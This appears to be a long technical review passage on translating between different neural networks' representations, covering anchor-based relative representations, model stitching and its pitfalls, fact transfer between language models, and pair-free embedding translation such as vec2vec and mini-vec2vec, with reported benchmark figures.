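An anchor can be two different items, one for each model, as long as they correspond. Norelli, Fumero and colleagues (2022), in *ASIF*, joined an image encoder to a separately trained text encoder through 1.6 million captioned images from the web. Neither encoder needs further training. To choose a caption for a new picture, ASIF

1. computes the picture's similarity to all 1.6 million images;
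2. keeps the 800 highest values, sets the rest to zero, and raises those 800 to the eighth power, so that 0.9 becomes 0.43 but 0.7 only 0.06;
3. does the same for each candidate caption, using the 1.6 million captions;
4. picks the candidate whose list is most similar to the picture's.

This works because similar images tend to have similar captions. On ImageNet, ASIF classified 60.9% of images correctly with an image encoder trained on labelled ImageNet pictures, and 53.0% with a smaller one trained without labels. The second figure is the fairer test of the method. OpenAI's CLIP, whose two encoders were trained together, reached 68.6% with 400 million captioned images but only 31.3% with 15 million. ASIF needs far fewer pairs because its encoders have already learned to group similar images and similar texts. But it still needs a large number of them. The results above used 1.6 million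 pairs, and with 10,000 its accuracy was 18%.

### Growing anchors from a small seed

Cannistraci, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapping Parallel Anchors for Relative Representations*, started with 15 known pairs and tried to find 285 more. They picked the new anchors in one space and gave each a random vector as its provisional partner in the other. Their algorithm then alternates between matching items across the spaces by their relative representations and moving the provisional partners to make the relative representations of matched items more similar. At the end it replaces each provisional partner with the nearest real embedding.

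For FastText and Word2Vec, the 15 seeds alone gave a mean reciprocal rank of 0.11 to 0.15. The grown set gave 0.99, slightly better than 300 true pairs. It can do better because the algorithm chooses partners that make the two spaces agree, whereas the true pairs were a random sample. With images, growing the set raised the score from about 0.03 to between 0.23 and 0.28, close to the score with 300 true pairs. The gain on star ratings across English and Spanish was smaller, from 0.41–0.44 to 0.46–0.48, compared with 0.50–0.51 for true pairs.

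The word test was favourable because both lists held the same 20,000 words in shuffled order, so every word had a match. The seeds only have to be good enough to make the first round of matching partly right, as in the self-learning loop that Artetxe and colleagues started from 25 word pairs.

Narayanaswamy and colleagues also combine a few anchors with the overall shape of the spaces. They fit a Procrustes map to the anchors, then adjust the rotation until the two clouds of vectors overlap as closely as possible, giving the anchors extra weight. Given very few English–French word pairs, their method found many more correct translations than the alternatives they tested. They report that complex spaces such as CLIP's often still need anchors.

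### Fitting a direct map instead

A classifier must be trained on relative representations to use them, which rules out most existing classifiers. In *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023) removed that requirement by using the anchors to fit a map directly from one space to the other. They put every coordinate on the same scale, padded the smaller space with zeros, and compared several types of map, including the Procrustes solution.

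On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, classifiers averaged 76% accuracy with their own encoders, 30% through relative representations and 71% through a Procrustes map. For sorting questions by type, the figures were 87%, 36% and 79%. The Procrustes map also beat an unrestricted linear map on all nine datasets. This supports the idea that the spaces differ mainly by a rotation, though restricting the map also helps by preventing it from fitting noise in the anchors. Maiorca and colleagues used hundreds of anchors, roughly as many as the spaces had dimensions.

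*Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection* (2024) converts an item's source vector into similarities to the anchors, then solves a set of linear equations to turn those similarities into a vector in the target space. More anchors describe the space in finer detail, but near-duplicate anchors make the equations unstable, so small errors in the similarities become large errors in the translated vector.

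### Which anchors to choose

Random anchors are a reasonable default for word vectors. Moschella and colleagues found that spreading anchors as far apart as possible hardly changed the word results, while using the most frequent words as anchors made them somewhat worse. For images, spreading anchors out raised the mean reciprocal rank from about 0.28 to 0.38. But anchors that are far apart in one model may be close together in another. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (2025) therefore selects anchors in each model, pools them, and draws the final set at random from the pool. It also replaces cosines with distances along the curved surface on which the data lie, which improved matching between images and text.

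Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, changed both the anchors and the measure of similarity. Each of their anchors is a weighted average of many items, with the same weights in every model. Averaging cancels some of the noise in individual embeddings, and training chooses weights that spread the anchors across the space. In place of cosine they use

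s(x, a) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

where μ is the average vector of the space and Σ its covariance matrix, which records how far the vectors spread in each direction. Subtracting μ removes any shift, and Σ⁻¹ cancels any stretching or skewing. Cosine is badly affected by stretching. If Model B tripled its first coordinate, its cosine-based description of "wolf" would change from (0.96, 0.60) to (0.75, −0.30).

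Svendsen and colleagues gave 3,300 simple sentences to four small language models and used one model's description of a sentence to look up the same sentence in another. The lookup succeeded 0.3% to 10% of the time with random anchors and cosine, and 82% to 96% of the time with the new method. On the 20 image categories, swapping one encoder for another never lowered the score by more than 3.4 points, even with RexNet and only 300 anchors. That suggests the number of anchors was not the main cause of RexNet's earlier failures. Both changes were necessary, because learned anchors did little for cosine and the new measure with random anchors often did worse than cosine.

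However, averaged anchors require more paired items than the number of anchors suggests. In the image tests, performance levelled off only when the 300 anchors drew on 5,000 to 10,000 items embedded by every model. *ReLATE* (2026) instead treats the anchors as free vectors and adjusts them in each space by training on paired images and text, so an anchor no longer corresponds to any example that a person could inspect.

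### How anchors fail

The simplest failure is a wrong correspondence. Suppose Model B lists its two anchors in the wrong order. Its description of "dog" then equals Model A's description of "cat", and its "car" is closest to A's "wolf". The match between "dog" and "cat" is perfect, so it doesn't reveal the mistake. A few poor anchors matter less when there are hundreds, and machine-translated reviews worked well as anchors in the experiments above.

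Anchors must also cover the subject. In tests by Norelli and colleagues, ASIF classified satellite images into ten types of land with 29.4% accuracy. Adding 100 captioned satellite images to the original 1.6 million pairs raised accuracy to 82.2%, with the same encoders. The original pairs evidently included too few images that resembled satellite images.

Better anchors can't repair every distortion. Cosine similarity tolerates rotation and rescaling, and the measure from Svendsen and colleagues also tolerates shifts and stretches. But neither gives matching descriptions if one model bends the space so that items close together in the other model end up far apart, so Svendsen and colleagues offer no guarantee under severe nonlinear distortion.

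### What two agents must already agree on

Two AI agents that use anchors to compare their terms must already agree on some examples, and how much agreement they need depends on the kind of anchor. When both agents embed the same sentence or image, they only have to agree that the input is the same. They don't need a common name for what it depicts, a shared definition, or similar coordinates. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* reports that brain scans of different people can be aligned when those people have been shown identical stimuli. This does not require them to agree on what the stimuli mean.

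Translated sentences and captioned images assume more, because someone has already judged that two different items mean the same thing. Norelli and colleagues stress that in ASIF, the pairs determine what an input means, not the encoders. If the captions were camera file names, even perfect encoders could not find the right label. Two agents with identical encoders but different captioned images could therefore interpret the same picture differently.

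Neither kind of anchor determines the boundary of a concept. Suppose both agents describe every item identically, including "wolf" as (0.96, 0.60), but one calls anything with a similarity to "dog" above 0.9 "dog-like", while the other requires 0.97. They agree that the anchor "dog" is dog-like and that the anchor "cat", at 0.8, is not, but only the first agent calls the wolf dog-like. To discover this disagreement, they would have to compare how they apply the term to items other than the anchors.

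## Can one model use another model's internal representations?

One model can often use another's internal representations if a simple map translates between them. The classifier swaps in the previous section joined two models at the last step, where a classifier takes an encoder's embedding as input. Model stitching can join them at any layer, which tests whether one network can continue a computation that another began. A trained map can make the hybrid work even when the two networks have learned quite different things, so the results need careful interpretation.

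### Cutting and joining two networks

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The lists between the input and the output are the network's internal representations, also called hidden states. Stitching network B into network A takes five steps:

1. Train both networks and freeze their parameters.
2. Cut each network after some layer. Keep the early layers of B, the sender, and the late layers of A, the receiver.
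3. Insert a simple map between them, usually a linear one.
4. Adjust only this map, using training examples of the receiver's task.
5. Measure the hybrid's error on new examples and subtract the receiver's own error.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, call the result the stitching penalty:

penalty = minₛ L(A₍>ℓ₎ ∘ s ∘ r) − L(A)

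r stands for the sender's early layers, s for the inserted map, A₍>ℓ₎ for the receiver's layers after layer ℓ, and L for the error on the task. ∘ means that the output of the function on its right goes into the function on its left.

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced the method. The receiver was AlexNet, which misclassified 43% of ImageNet test pictures on its own. One sender was also trained on ImageNet, and the other was trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs. The table gives the hybrids' error rates.

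| Cut after convolutional layer | Sender trained on ImageNet | Sender trained on Places |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 65% |

Without a fitted map, the error exceeded 99%. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the first two layers compute generic descriptions of an image, while the fifth is more specific to the task.

Bansal and colleagues used stitching to test whether all successful networks end up with roughly the same internal representations. They trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and could stitch them at every layer with a penalty of at most about 3 percentage points. They could also stitch networks trained without labels into networks trained with labels. When they used an untrained network as the sender, as a control, the penalty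 was high, especially at late cuts, so the inserted map could not have been solving the task by itself.

### Why use is a different test from shape

For one pair of networks, one trained with labels and one without, CKA varied between 0.35 and 0.9 from layer to layer, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. The two measures can disagree because CKA counts every coordinate, whether or not later layers need it. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, adding 1,000 coordinates of random noise to a representation lowers CKA, but a stitch can discard the noise. CKA can also overstate similarity because it gives most weight to the directions in which vectors vary most. Two spaces can score close to 1 even if one lacks a minor direction on which the answer depends.

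Stitching results can also depend on which network supplies the early layers, whereas CKA gives the same score in both directions. When Bansal and colleagues replaced the early layers of a network trained on 10,000 images with those of a network trained on 25,000, the hybrid did better than the original 10,000-image network. They took this to mean that the network trained on more images had learned a better version of the same representation.

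The geometric similarity between two models' representations is still related to how well one model can use the other's. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) bounds the error of a stitched model using kernel alignment, the family of scores that includes CKA.

### Hybrids that should not have worked

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that a map could feed the output of late layers in one small image network into much earlier layers of another with high accuracy, although those layers normally do different jobs. They suspected that the map was finding states that happened to give the right answer, rather than reproducing the second network's usual states.

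In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) built cases in which they knew what each network had learned. They began with handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with one colour for each digit. One classifier had learned to use only the colour and another only the shape. Stitching the colour classifier into the shape classifier worked at every layer they tried, so the two had compatible representations by the usual standard.

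The colour classifier might still have passed on some information about shape, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits altogether. They trained the sender and fitted the map on plain patches of colour, so that red came out as one digit and green as another. They also tested stranger hybrids. In the table, the first row holds for every cut they tested, and the other two rows hold for the latest cut.

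| Sender | Receiver | Accuracy of the hybrid on the sender's data | Receiver's accuracy on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier of plain colour patches | Classifier of handwritten digits | 100% | 99% |
| ImageNet classifier, tested on ten categories | Classifier of birdsong recordings | 88% | 78% |
| Random noise in clusters, with no network behind it | ImageNet classifier | 100% | 76% |

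Smith and colleagues think these hybrids work because the sender's vectors form well-separated clusters. Accuracy fell when they spread the noise more widely around each cluster's centre. Linear algebra also supports this explanation. If no cluster centre is a weighted sum of the others, a linear map can send the centres to any chosen points, so ten clusters of anything can become the ten clusters that a digit classifier expects. They also stitched a digit classifier to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that a picture of a 7 came out as "8", and this worked well at the later layers.

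They also question whether stitching can rank representations. Replacing the shape classifier's early layers with the colour classifier's improved on the shape classifier's accuracy, which would imply that the colour classifier's layers are better. But at some layers, the reverse swap also improved on the colour classifier's accuracy.

Some stitches did fail. The clustered noise scored under 5% at the two earliest points where it was stitched into the ImageNet classifier. Even a failure is hard to interpret, though, because training may have missed a good map.

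### Fitting the map to states instead of answers

The usual procedure rewards the map for correct answers, however it gets them. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compared this with direct matching, which fits the map to the receiver's own states:

minimise the average of ‖s(r(x)) − A₍≤ℓ₎(x)‖ over inputs x

A₍≤ℓ₎(x) is the state the receiver itself would have computed from x. Fitting the map doesn't use the task's labels, and if the map is linear, a standard formula gives the solution.

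Balogh and Jelasity's simplest check was whether each layer of a network came out as most similar to itself. With maps trained on the task, it did so only 64% of the time in a convolutional network and 24% in a vision transformer. Direct matching passed every time. They also trained detectors to recognise states unlike those a layer normally produces. In most cases, these detectors could completely separate the task-trained map's outputs from the receiver's genuine states. The map evidently relied on the receiver's response to unfamiliar inputs. Balogh and Jelasity still accept a failed task-trained stitch as evidence that two representations differ, but Smith and colleagues would not.

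Direct matching doesn't fully answer the criticism. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 pictures with an added coloured pixel that indicated the category. The classifier did little better than chance on ordinary pictures, so it had learned the pixel rather than the objects. Even with direct matching, it still stitched well into the late layers of an ordinary classifier as long as the pictures contained the pixel.

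Their remedy is to fit the map on different data. For each training picture, they start from random noise and adjust it until the sender represents it almost exactly as it represents the picture. They fit the map on these artificial inputs, with the receiver's response to them as the target, and test the hybrid on real pictures. If both networks rely on the same features, the receiver responds to an artificial input much as it would to the original. But when the sender is the pixel classifier, an input matched to a cat picture need not produce the receiver's usual response to a cat, so the map learns the wrong target. In this case, agreement between the hybrid and the receiver quickly fell to chance. Agreement was higher for an ordinary classifier with different starting weights. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they point out that there is no independent measure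 of how similar two networks are.

### Plato's Key: moving a fact between language models

*Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a rotation to transfer single hidden states between language models. A rotation has much less freedom than an arbitrary linear map because it can't change the distances between clusters. The name refers to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality.

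A language model computes a hidden state for every word or word fragment at every layer. When it completes "The capital of Germany is", its early and middle layers build a state at "Germany" that the later layers use to look up the answer. Cheng and colleagues compare this state to a key that retrieves a stored value. They took the state at "France" from one model (the donor), translated it, and put it in place of the state at "Germany" in a second model (the recipient). If the swap worked, the recipient answered "Paris". The donor supplied only the key, so the recipient's later layers still had to find the answer.

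The translation of a donor state z_A is

ẑ_B = μ_B + sR(z_A − μ_A)

where μ_A and μ_B are the average states of donor and recipient. R is the Procrustes solution for the centred states, or its semi-orthogonal version when the two models have different dimensions. The scale s is the overall size of the recipient's centred states divided by that of the donor's, so that the translated states are about as spread out as the recipient's own.

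The map is supervised. Cheng and colleagues fitted it for each pair of models on fewer than 5,000 facts that both models could recall. They also used known facts to choose the layers for the swap. They split the facts by subject, so no subject in the test set, such as a country, was used in the fitting. They used 8,800 facts of 16 kinds, such as capitals and authors, and 20 pairs drawn from 12 models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. The main test also covered only facts that both models could recall.

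The recipient gave the donor's answer in a median of 41% of swaps (range 34% to 46% across pairs). Inserting the recipient's own state for "France" worked in a median of 55%, so the translated states did about three quarters as well as native ones. Random and shuffled rotations never exceeded 2.2%. Pairs from the same family had no great advantage. Qwen2.5-14B to Qwen2.5-7B reached 37%, while the best pair, GLM-4-9B to Llama-3.1-8B, reached 46%.

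More flexible maps rarely helped. A small neural network did significantly better than the rotation for one pair and worse for 11. The translation with the smallest error was also not the most usable one. Choosing the scale s to minimise the squared error made the results worse for 13 pairs and better for none. When two spaces don't match exactly, least squares shrinks the translated vectors, which reduces the average error but gives the recipient states that are too small. Ridge regression, a linear fit that also shrinks its output, did worse than the rotation for 11 pairs, but for only three after rescaling.

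Chaining two rotations, from model A to B and then from B to C, kept a median of 99% of the accuracy of going directly from A to C. If each rotation had introduced its own distortion, the errors should have added up, so this result suggests that many models share a structure. A rotation restricted to each model's 256 main directions of variation kept a median of 74% of the full rotation's accuracy.

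Cheng and colleagues also tested facts that a recipient model had stored but failed to recall. A translated state from a donor model recovered 18% of them, compared with 1.1% or less for controls, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Team Uses Plato's Key to Transfer AI Signals* (2026).

The criticism of stitching applies less strongly here, because nobody trained the map to produce right answers, and moving ten clusters to convenient places would not produce the correct capital for a country left out of the fitting. But looking up one fact is a narrow use. Two models could exchange their states for "France" in this way and still differ in much else that they associate with the country.

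*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) supports the result with language models that had each learned a single language. It fits a rotation using the models' internal states at the end of translated sentences, then applies it unchanged to a word in the middle of a factual prompt. Transfers between English and French, German, Spanish, Japanese or Chinese succeeded 66% to 85% of the time, compared with 76% to 98% within one model. These figures aren't comparable with the 41% because the two studies score success differently, but they show that the rotation can be fitted on a different kind of task from the one used to test it.

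Transferring a whole prompt is harder to do reliably. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (Rouhani, 2026) translated the cache in which a language model stores its intermediate results for a text, so that a larger or smaller model of the same family doesn't have to process the text itself. A linear map fitted on 500 passages kept 73% to 98% of the receiving model's accuracy for four pairs of models, but accuracy dropped sharply for two other pairs. A nonlinear map recovered part of the loss, up to 37 percentage points on one benchmark.

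### Stitching without known pairs

Cheng and colleagues also tried Wasserstein Procrustes, which Grave and colleagues designed to align word vectors without a dictionary. It did significantly worse than Cheng and colleagues' rotation for 16 of the 20 pairs and no better for the other four. But for simpler networks, a rotation found without paired examples can come close to a supervised one.

Narayanaswamy and colleagues call their method Hyperspherical Geodesic Alignment, or HGA. It scales all vectors to length 1, which places them on a sphere, and looks for the rotation or reflection R that maximises

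J(R) = (1/mn) Σᵢⱼ exp(−θᵢⱼ² / 2σ²)

where θᵢⱼ is the angle between the i-th source vector after rotation and the j-th target vector, and m and n are the numbers of vectors. Every source vector counts with every target vector, so the formula needs no pairs. J is high when dense regions of one cloud lie on dense regions of the other.

The width σ sets how close two vectors must be to contribute much to J. HGA starts from a random rotation with σ at about 4 radians, where even opposite vectors contribute 0.73 out of a possible 1, so the search first matches the rough outline of the clouds. It then lowers σ in stages to about 0.1. At that width, two vectors 17 degrees apart contribute only 0.01, so the alignment depends on fine detail. Many runs get stuck in a wrong alignment early, so Narayanaswamy and colleagues ran the search 50 times for each dataset and kept the rotation with the highest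 J, which is also a rough sign of quality.

Researchers stitched together pairs of image classifiers, using 1,024 images to find the rotation. The supervised baseline is a Procrustes map fitted to pairs of vectors known to come from the same image. Latent Functional Maps, an earlier method, can also work without pairs. MNIST is a set of images of handwritten digits.

| Dataset | Procrustes with 1,024 pairs | HGA without pairs | Latent Functional Maps without pairs |
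|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.79% | 96.55% | 27.73% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.48% | 72.80% | 19.62% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.51% | 31.20% | 1.42% |

HGA didn't use the labels, so it couldn't have rearranged the clusters to suit the task, as a stitch trained on the task can. But accuracy on ten categories doesn't measure how well individual images match within a category. The conditions were also favourable, since the two networks in each pair had the same architecture and were trained on the same dataset.

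On MNIST, stitching accuracy hardly changed when Narayanaswamy and colleagues replaced up to 85% of HGA's anchors with images of the wrong digit. But small changes to the method's settings could have large, unexplained effects, and finding a good alignment took about an hour. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, they identified the best settings by comparing stitching accuracies, which requires labelled data. HGA often still needed anchors for FastText word vectors, as it did for CLIP's embeddings.

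## How are embeddings of whole texts translated without any pairs?

The first method for whole texts, vec2vec, trains a neural network against discriminators, much as MUSE did for words. A later one, mini-vec2vec, groups the texts in each space into clusters, matches clusters across the spaces by comparing the similarities among clusters within each space, and fits a rotation. At their best, both methods produce translations whose nearest target vector almost always belongs to the right text. But vec2vec often fails on unrelated encoders and takes days to train, while mini-vec2vec nearly always succeeds and takes minutes.

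### Why texts are harder than words

The methods for word vectors rely on a limited vocabulary, where word frequency helps to roughly align the two languages' word lists. VecMap, for example, starts by comparing only the most frequent words of each language. Whole texts have no comparable list of common items because most occur only once, and two samples may not share a single text.

This is a direct problem for optimal transport, which can't find an embedding's true match if the other set doesn't contain it. Even when Jha and colleagues ran it on embeddings of the same texts, the true match ranked between 2,664th and 3,888th of 8,192 on average for encoders with different backbones.

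Schnaus and colleagues tried several of the older initialization methods on passages embedded with GTR and GTE. VecMap's sorted similarities gave a FOSCTTM of 0.50, which is chance, and Gromov-Wasserstein matching gave 0.46 to 0.53. They measured both before any refinement. The complete word methods might do better, since VecMap's initial dictionary for words was also very poor, but refinement would have to start from matches that are barely better than chance.

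### vec2vec: an adversarial translator

Jha and colleagues imagine someone who has a set of vectors from an unknown encoder and can run a different encoder freely. This person knows only general facts about the hidden texts, such as their language. The translator, vec2vec, sends vectors from both encoders through a common intermediate space, called the latent space. It has three kinds of parts, all of them small neural networks:

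- The input adapters, A₁ and A₂, convert each encoder's vectors into latent vectors.
- A shared network, T, processes latent vectors from both encoders. The paper calls T a backbone, but it is unrelated to the pretrained backbones of the encoders.
- The output adapters, B₁ and B₂, convert latent vectors into each encoder's space.

Combining these parts gives two translations and two reconstructions:

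F₁ = B₂ ∘ T ∘ A₁ (first space to second)

F₂ = B₁ ∘ T ∘ A₂ (second space to first)

R₁ = B₁ ∘ T ∘ A₁ and R₂ = B₂ ∘ T ∘ A₂ (each space back to itself)

Four discriminators train against these networks. Two learn to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, one in each encoder's space. The other two work in the latent space and push the two encoders' latent vectors towards the same distribution.

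Three further losses keep the translator from producing realistic vectors that have nothing to do with the input. Let x stand for vectors from the first encoder and y for vectors from the second, and let E be the average over them. The reconstruction loss penalises the adapters for losing information:

L_rec = E‖R₁(x) − x‖² + E‖R₂(y) − y‖²

The cycle-consistency loss, which Jha and colleagues borrowed from work on translating between unpaired sets of images, requires a round trip to end where it began:

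L_CC = E‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖² + E‖F₁(F₂(y)) − y‖²

The third loss preserves pairwise similarities. For a batch of n vectors from each encoder, it is

L_VSP = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ [(xᵢ·xⱼ − F₁(xᵢ)·F₁(xⱼ))² + (yᵢ·yⱼ − F₂(yᵢ)·F₂(yⱼ))²]

The formula printed in the paper compares the dot products of the x vectors with those of the translated y vectors. This looks like a notation error, since the two batches contain unrelated texts. The version above therefore compares each batch with its own translation. Training minimises a weighted sum of the three losses and the adversarial loss.

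The three losses can't determine the right translation without the discriminators. If F₁ is an arbitrary rotation and F₂ is its inverse, every round trip ends where it began and every similarity stays the same, even if all the translations land far from their targets. The adapters can also be chosen to make reconstruction perfect. Only the discriminators compare translations with real target vectors, so the information that identifies the right rotation has to come from them.

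That information must come from fairly fine detail. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves this for whitened embeddings, which have an average of zero, equal spread in every direction and no correlations. Rotating them changes neither their average nor their spread, so a method has to use higher-order structure, such as the arrangement of clusters, to find the right rotation. Real text embeddings are not whitened, so one could try to line up the directions in which each set of embeddings spreads most. Schnaus and colleagues tested a starting alignment of this kind on GTR and GTE and again got a FOSCTTM of 0.50.

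### Results on Natural Questions

Jha and colleagues trained and tested vec2vec on Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. Each encoder in a pair embedded one million short passages, and no passage appeared in both sets. The test used 65,536 other passages, in batches of 8,192 candidates. The five encoders gave 20 directions of translation. Top-1 accuracy ranged from 0.82 (E5 to GTR) to 1.00, and the mean rank was never worse than 5.2.

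Both sets of passages came from the same collection, which made translation easier. Accuracy was often much lower when Jha and colleagues applied the same translators to medical records.

The amount of data from the unknown encoder matters if the vectors come from a stolen database, since the thief can't produce more of them. Jha and colleagues varied it for GTE to GTR while keeping one million vectors from the target encoder:

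| Source vectors | Top-1 accuracy | Mean rank of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1,462 |
| 50,000 | 0.81 | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.85 | 4.5 |
| 500,000 | 0.92 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.92 | 2.7 |

They also removed parts of the method for GTE to GTR. Removing any one of the similarity loss, the cycle loss or the latent discriminators reduced top-1 accuracy from 0.91 to 0.00, as did skipping the tuning of the training settings. The average cosine stayed between 0.47 and 0.58 in all these failures, which again shows how little can be learned from that measure alone. The results suggest that every part is necessary, but Jha and colleagues report only 25 fully trained translators, which appears to leave one run per ablation. Training often fails for unrelated encoders, so some of these zeros could be due to bad luck.

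Most of the text encoders in these tests are small, with 109 to 278 million parameters. The exception is a Qwen3 embedding model, which has 4 billion parameters and produces 2,560-dimensional vectors. Top-1 accuracy was 0.92 from GTE to Qwen and 0.88 in the other direction, though among only 1,024 candidates. Training this translator took 20 days on an A100 data-centre GPU. Translation to and from CLIP, which learned partly from images, was much less accurate.

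### Are the encoders really independent?

Six of the 20 directions connect GTE, E5 and Stella, the BERT-based encoders whose vectors match almost perfectly without translation. From GTE to E5, vec2vec made the match slightly worse, raising the mean rank from 1.0 for the untranslated vectors to 5.2 for the translations.

The other 14 directions connect different backbones, and there the untranslated vectors match no better than chance. vec2vec's top-1 accuracy in these directions had a median of 0.98, so its success does not depend on a shared backbone. Reaching that accuracy, however, was much harder. Jha and colleagues trained 15 translators with different random starting weights for a related pair and 15 for an unrelated pair, each for ten passes through the data. For the related pair, 14 runs reached a top-1 accuracy of 80% and the last reached 72%. For the unrelated pair, only three reached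 80%. (The paper labels both pairs as E5 to GTE, so it is unclear which unrelated pair they used.)

The main results come from the best of several starts. If one run in five succeeds, an attacker needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success, and each run takes one to seven days on a GPU. The attacker would also have to recognise the successful run without any true pairs.

Jha and colleagues present their results as support for a strong form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which adds that the common structure is usable. It holds that networks with the same objective and type of input, but different data and architectures, converge on a universal latent space, so one can learn to translate between them without any pairs.

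The 14 cross-backbone results support the claim about translation. The claim about a universal space goes further than the experiments, because each of the ten vec2vec translators learns its own latent space for two encoders, which doesn't show that all five encoders share one. The latent space also looks unnecessary, since the next method maps one encoder's vectors directly onto another's.

### mini-vec2vec: matching clusters instead of texts

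Dar suspected that a linear map would be enough and looked for a way to find it without adversarial training. Two samples of texts may have no text in common, but if they come from similar sources they should cover the same themes. Clusters of similar texts can therefore act as landmarks. The method works as follows:

1. Subtract each space's average vector and scale every vector to length 1. The average makes up roughly 30% to 70% of a vector's length, so it would otherwise hide much of the variation.
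2. Divide each space into 20 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby vectors, and compute the centre of each cluster.
3. Match the 20 centres in one space to the 20 in the other, using only the similarities within each space.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thirty times. Describe every text by its similarity to all 600 matched centres. This is a relative representation whose anchors come from the matching instead of from known pairs.
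5. For each source vector, find the 50 target vectors with the most similar descriptions and average them. The source vector and this average form a pseudo-pair.
6. Fit a rotation to the pseudo-pairs with the Procrustes solution.
7. Refine the map. Translate 10,000 source vectors, average the 50 nearest targets of each, fit a new rotation, and take the mean of the old and new maps. Repeat this 50 to 100 times.
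8. Make one last correction with 500 clusters. Translate the source centres, let k-means adjust them to the target vectors, fit a rotation to the centres before and after, and average it into the map.

The averages in steps 5 and 7 replace the single nearest neighbour that word methods use. A source text usually has no true counterpart in the target sample, but the average of 50 similar texts estimates where its counterpart would be.

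Step 3 is a quadratic assignment problem. If Sᴬ and Sᴮ are the tables of cosine similarities between the centres in each space, the task is to find the one-to-one matching π that maximises

Σᵢⱼ Sᴬᵢⱼ × Sᴮ_π(i)π(j)

Each term depends on the partners of two centres at once, which makes the problem hard. If we treat the three words in the earlier example of Models A and B as cluster centres and ignore each one's similarity to itself, the right matching scores 2 × (0.8² + 0.6² + 0²) = 2.00. Swapping "dog" and "car" gives 2 × (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0²) = 1.92, so a little noise could make the wrong matching score higher.

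For one-to-one matchings, maximising this score is the same as minimising the Gromov-Wasserstein distortion that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used for words. The important difference is that this problem has 20 centres instead of thousands of items, though that still allows about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ matchings. Dar's solver starts from a matching, swaps partners as long as this raises the score, and keeps the best result of 30 attempts. Some of the resulting matchings are still wrong, so step 4 combines thirty of them. The correct matchings reinforce each other in the descriptions, despite the noise from the wrong ones.

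Dar used 60,000 passages from Natural Questions. Setting aside 8,192 for testing left about 25,900 per encoder, far fewer than vec2vec's one million. One run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. Across all 20 directions, top-1 accuracy was between 0.96 and 1.00 and the mean rank was at most 1.10. The table compares top-1 accuracy in seven directions. The vec2vec figures come from selected runs, while the mini-vec2vec figures are averages of three.

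| Direction | Same backbone? | No translation | vec2vec | mini-vec2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to Stella | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GTE to E5 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Granite to GTR | No | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Stella to GTR | No | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| GTE to GTR | No | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| GTR to E5 | No | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| E5 to GTR | No | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.96 |

Dar saw failures only between GTR and GTE. With 20 clusters, the method often produced a poorer map for this pair, so the figures above use 30. This made failures rarer, but some still occurred when translating from GTR to GTE. Even the failed runs had a top-1 accuracy of about 90% and a mean rank of 5 to 10.

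### Average runs compared

Schnaus and colleagues tested both methods again in October 2026, along with their own, GeoWarP, which builds on mini-vec2vec's cluster matching. They used the same five encoders and gave each 250,000 passages from Natural Questions. They ran every method five times in ten directions and averaged all the runs, because someone without pairs can't tell which run is best.

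| Method | Average FOSCTTM | Mean rank, Granite to E5 | Mean rank, GTR to GTE | Mean rank, Stella to GTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vec2vec | 0.41 | 4,186 | 4,333 | 1,143 |
| mini-vec2vec | 0.0003 | 1.0 | 20.6 | 1.0 |
| GeoWarP | 0.0000 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

vec2vec's FOSCTTM is close to chance here, whereas Jha and colleagues reported a mean rank of 1.1 from Granite to E5. Failed runs explain much of the difference. If only one run in five succeeds and the rest end up at chance (0.5), the average FOSCTTM is 0.4.

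Failed starts don't explain the result for Stella and GTE, though. Both are built on BERT, and training was fairly stable for the related pair that Jha and colleagues tested. Leaving the vectors untranslated would have given a mean rank of 1. The smaller training sets probably aren't the whole reason either, since vec2vec had reached a top-1 accuracy of 0.85 on a harder pair with 100,000 source vectors. Differences in training settings may have contributed, as vec2vec is sensitive to them.

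mini-vec2vec did almost perfectly except from GTR to GTE, the pair that had already caused trouble for Dar. Its mean rank there varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 36.5, so one or two bad runs probably account for most of the average.

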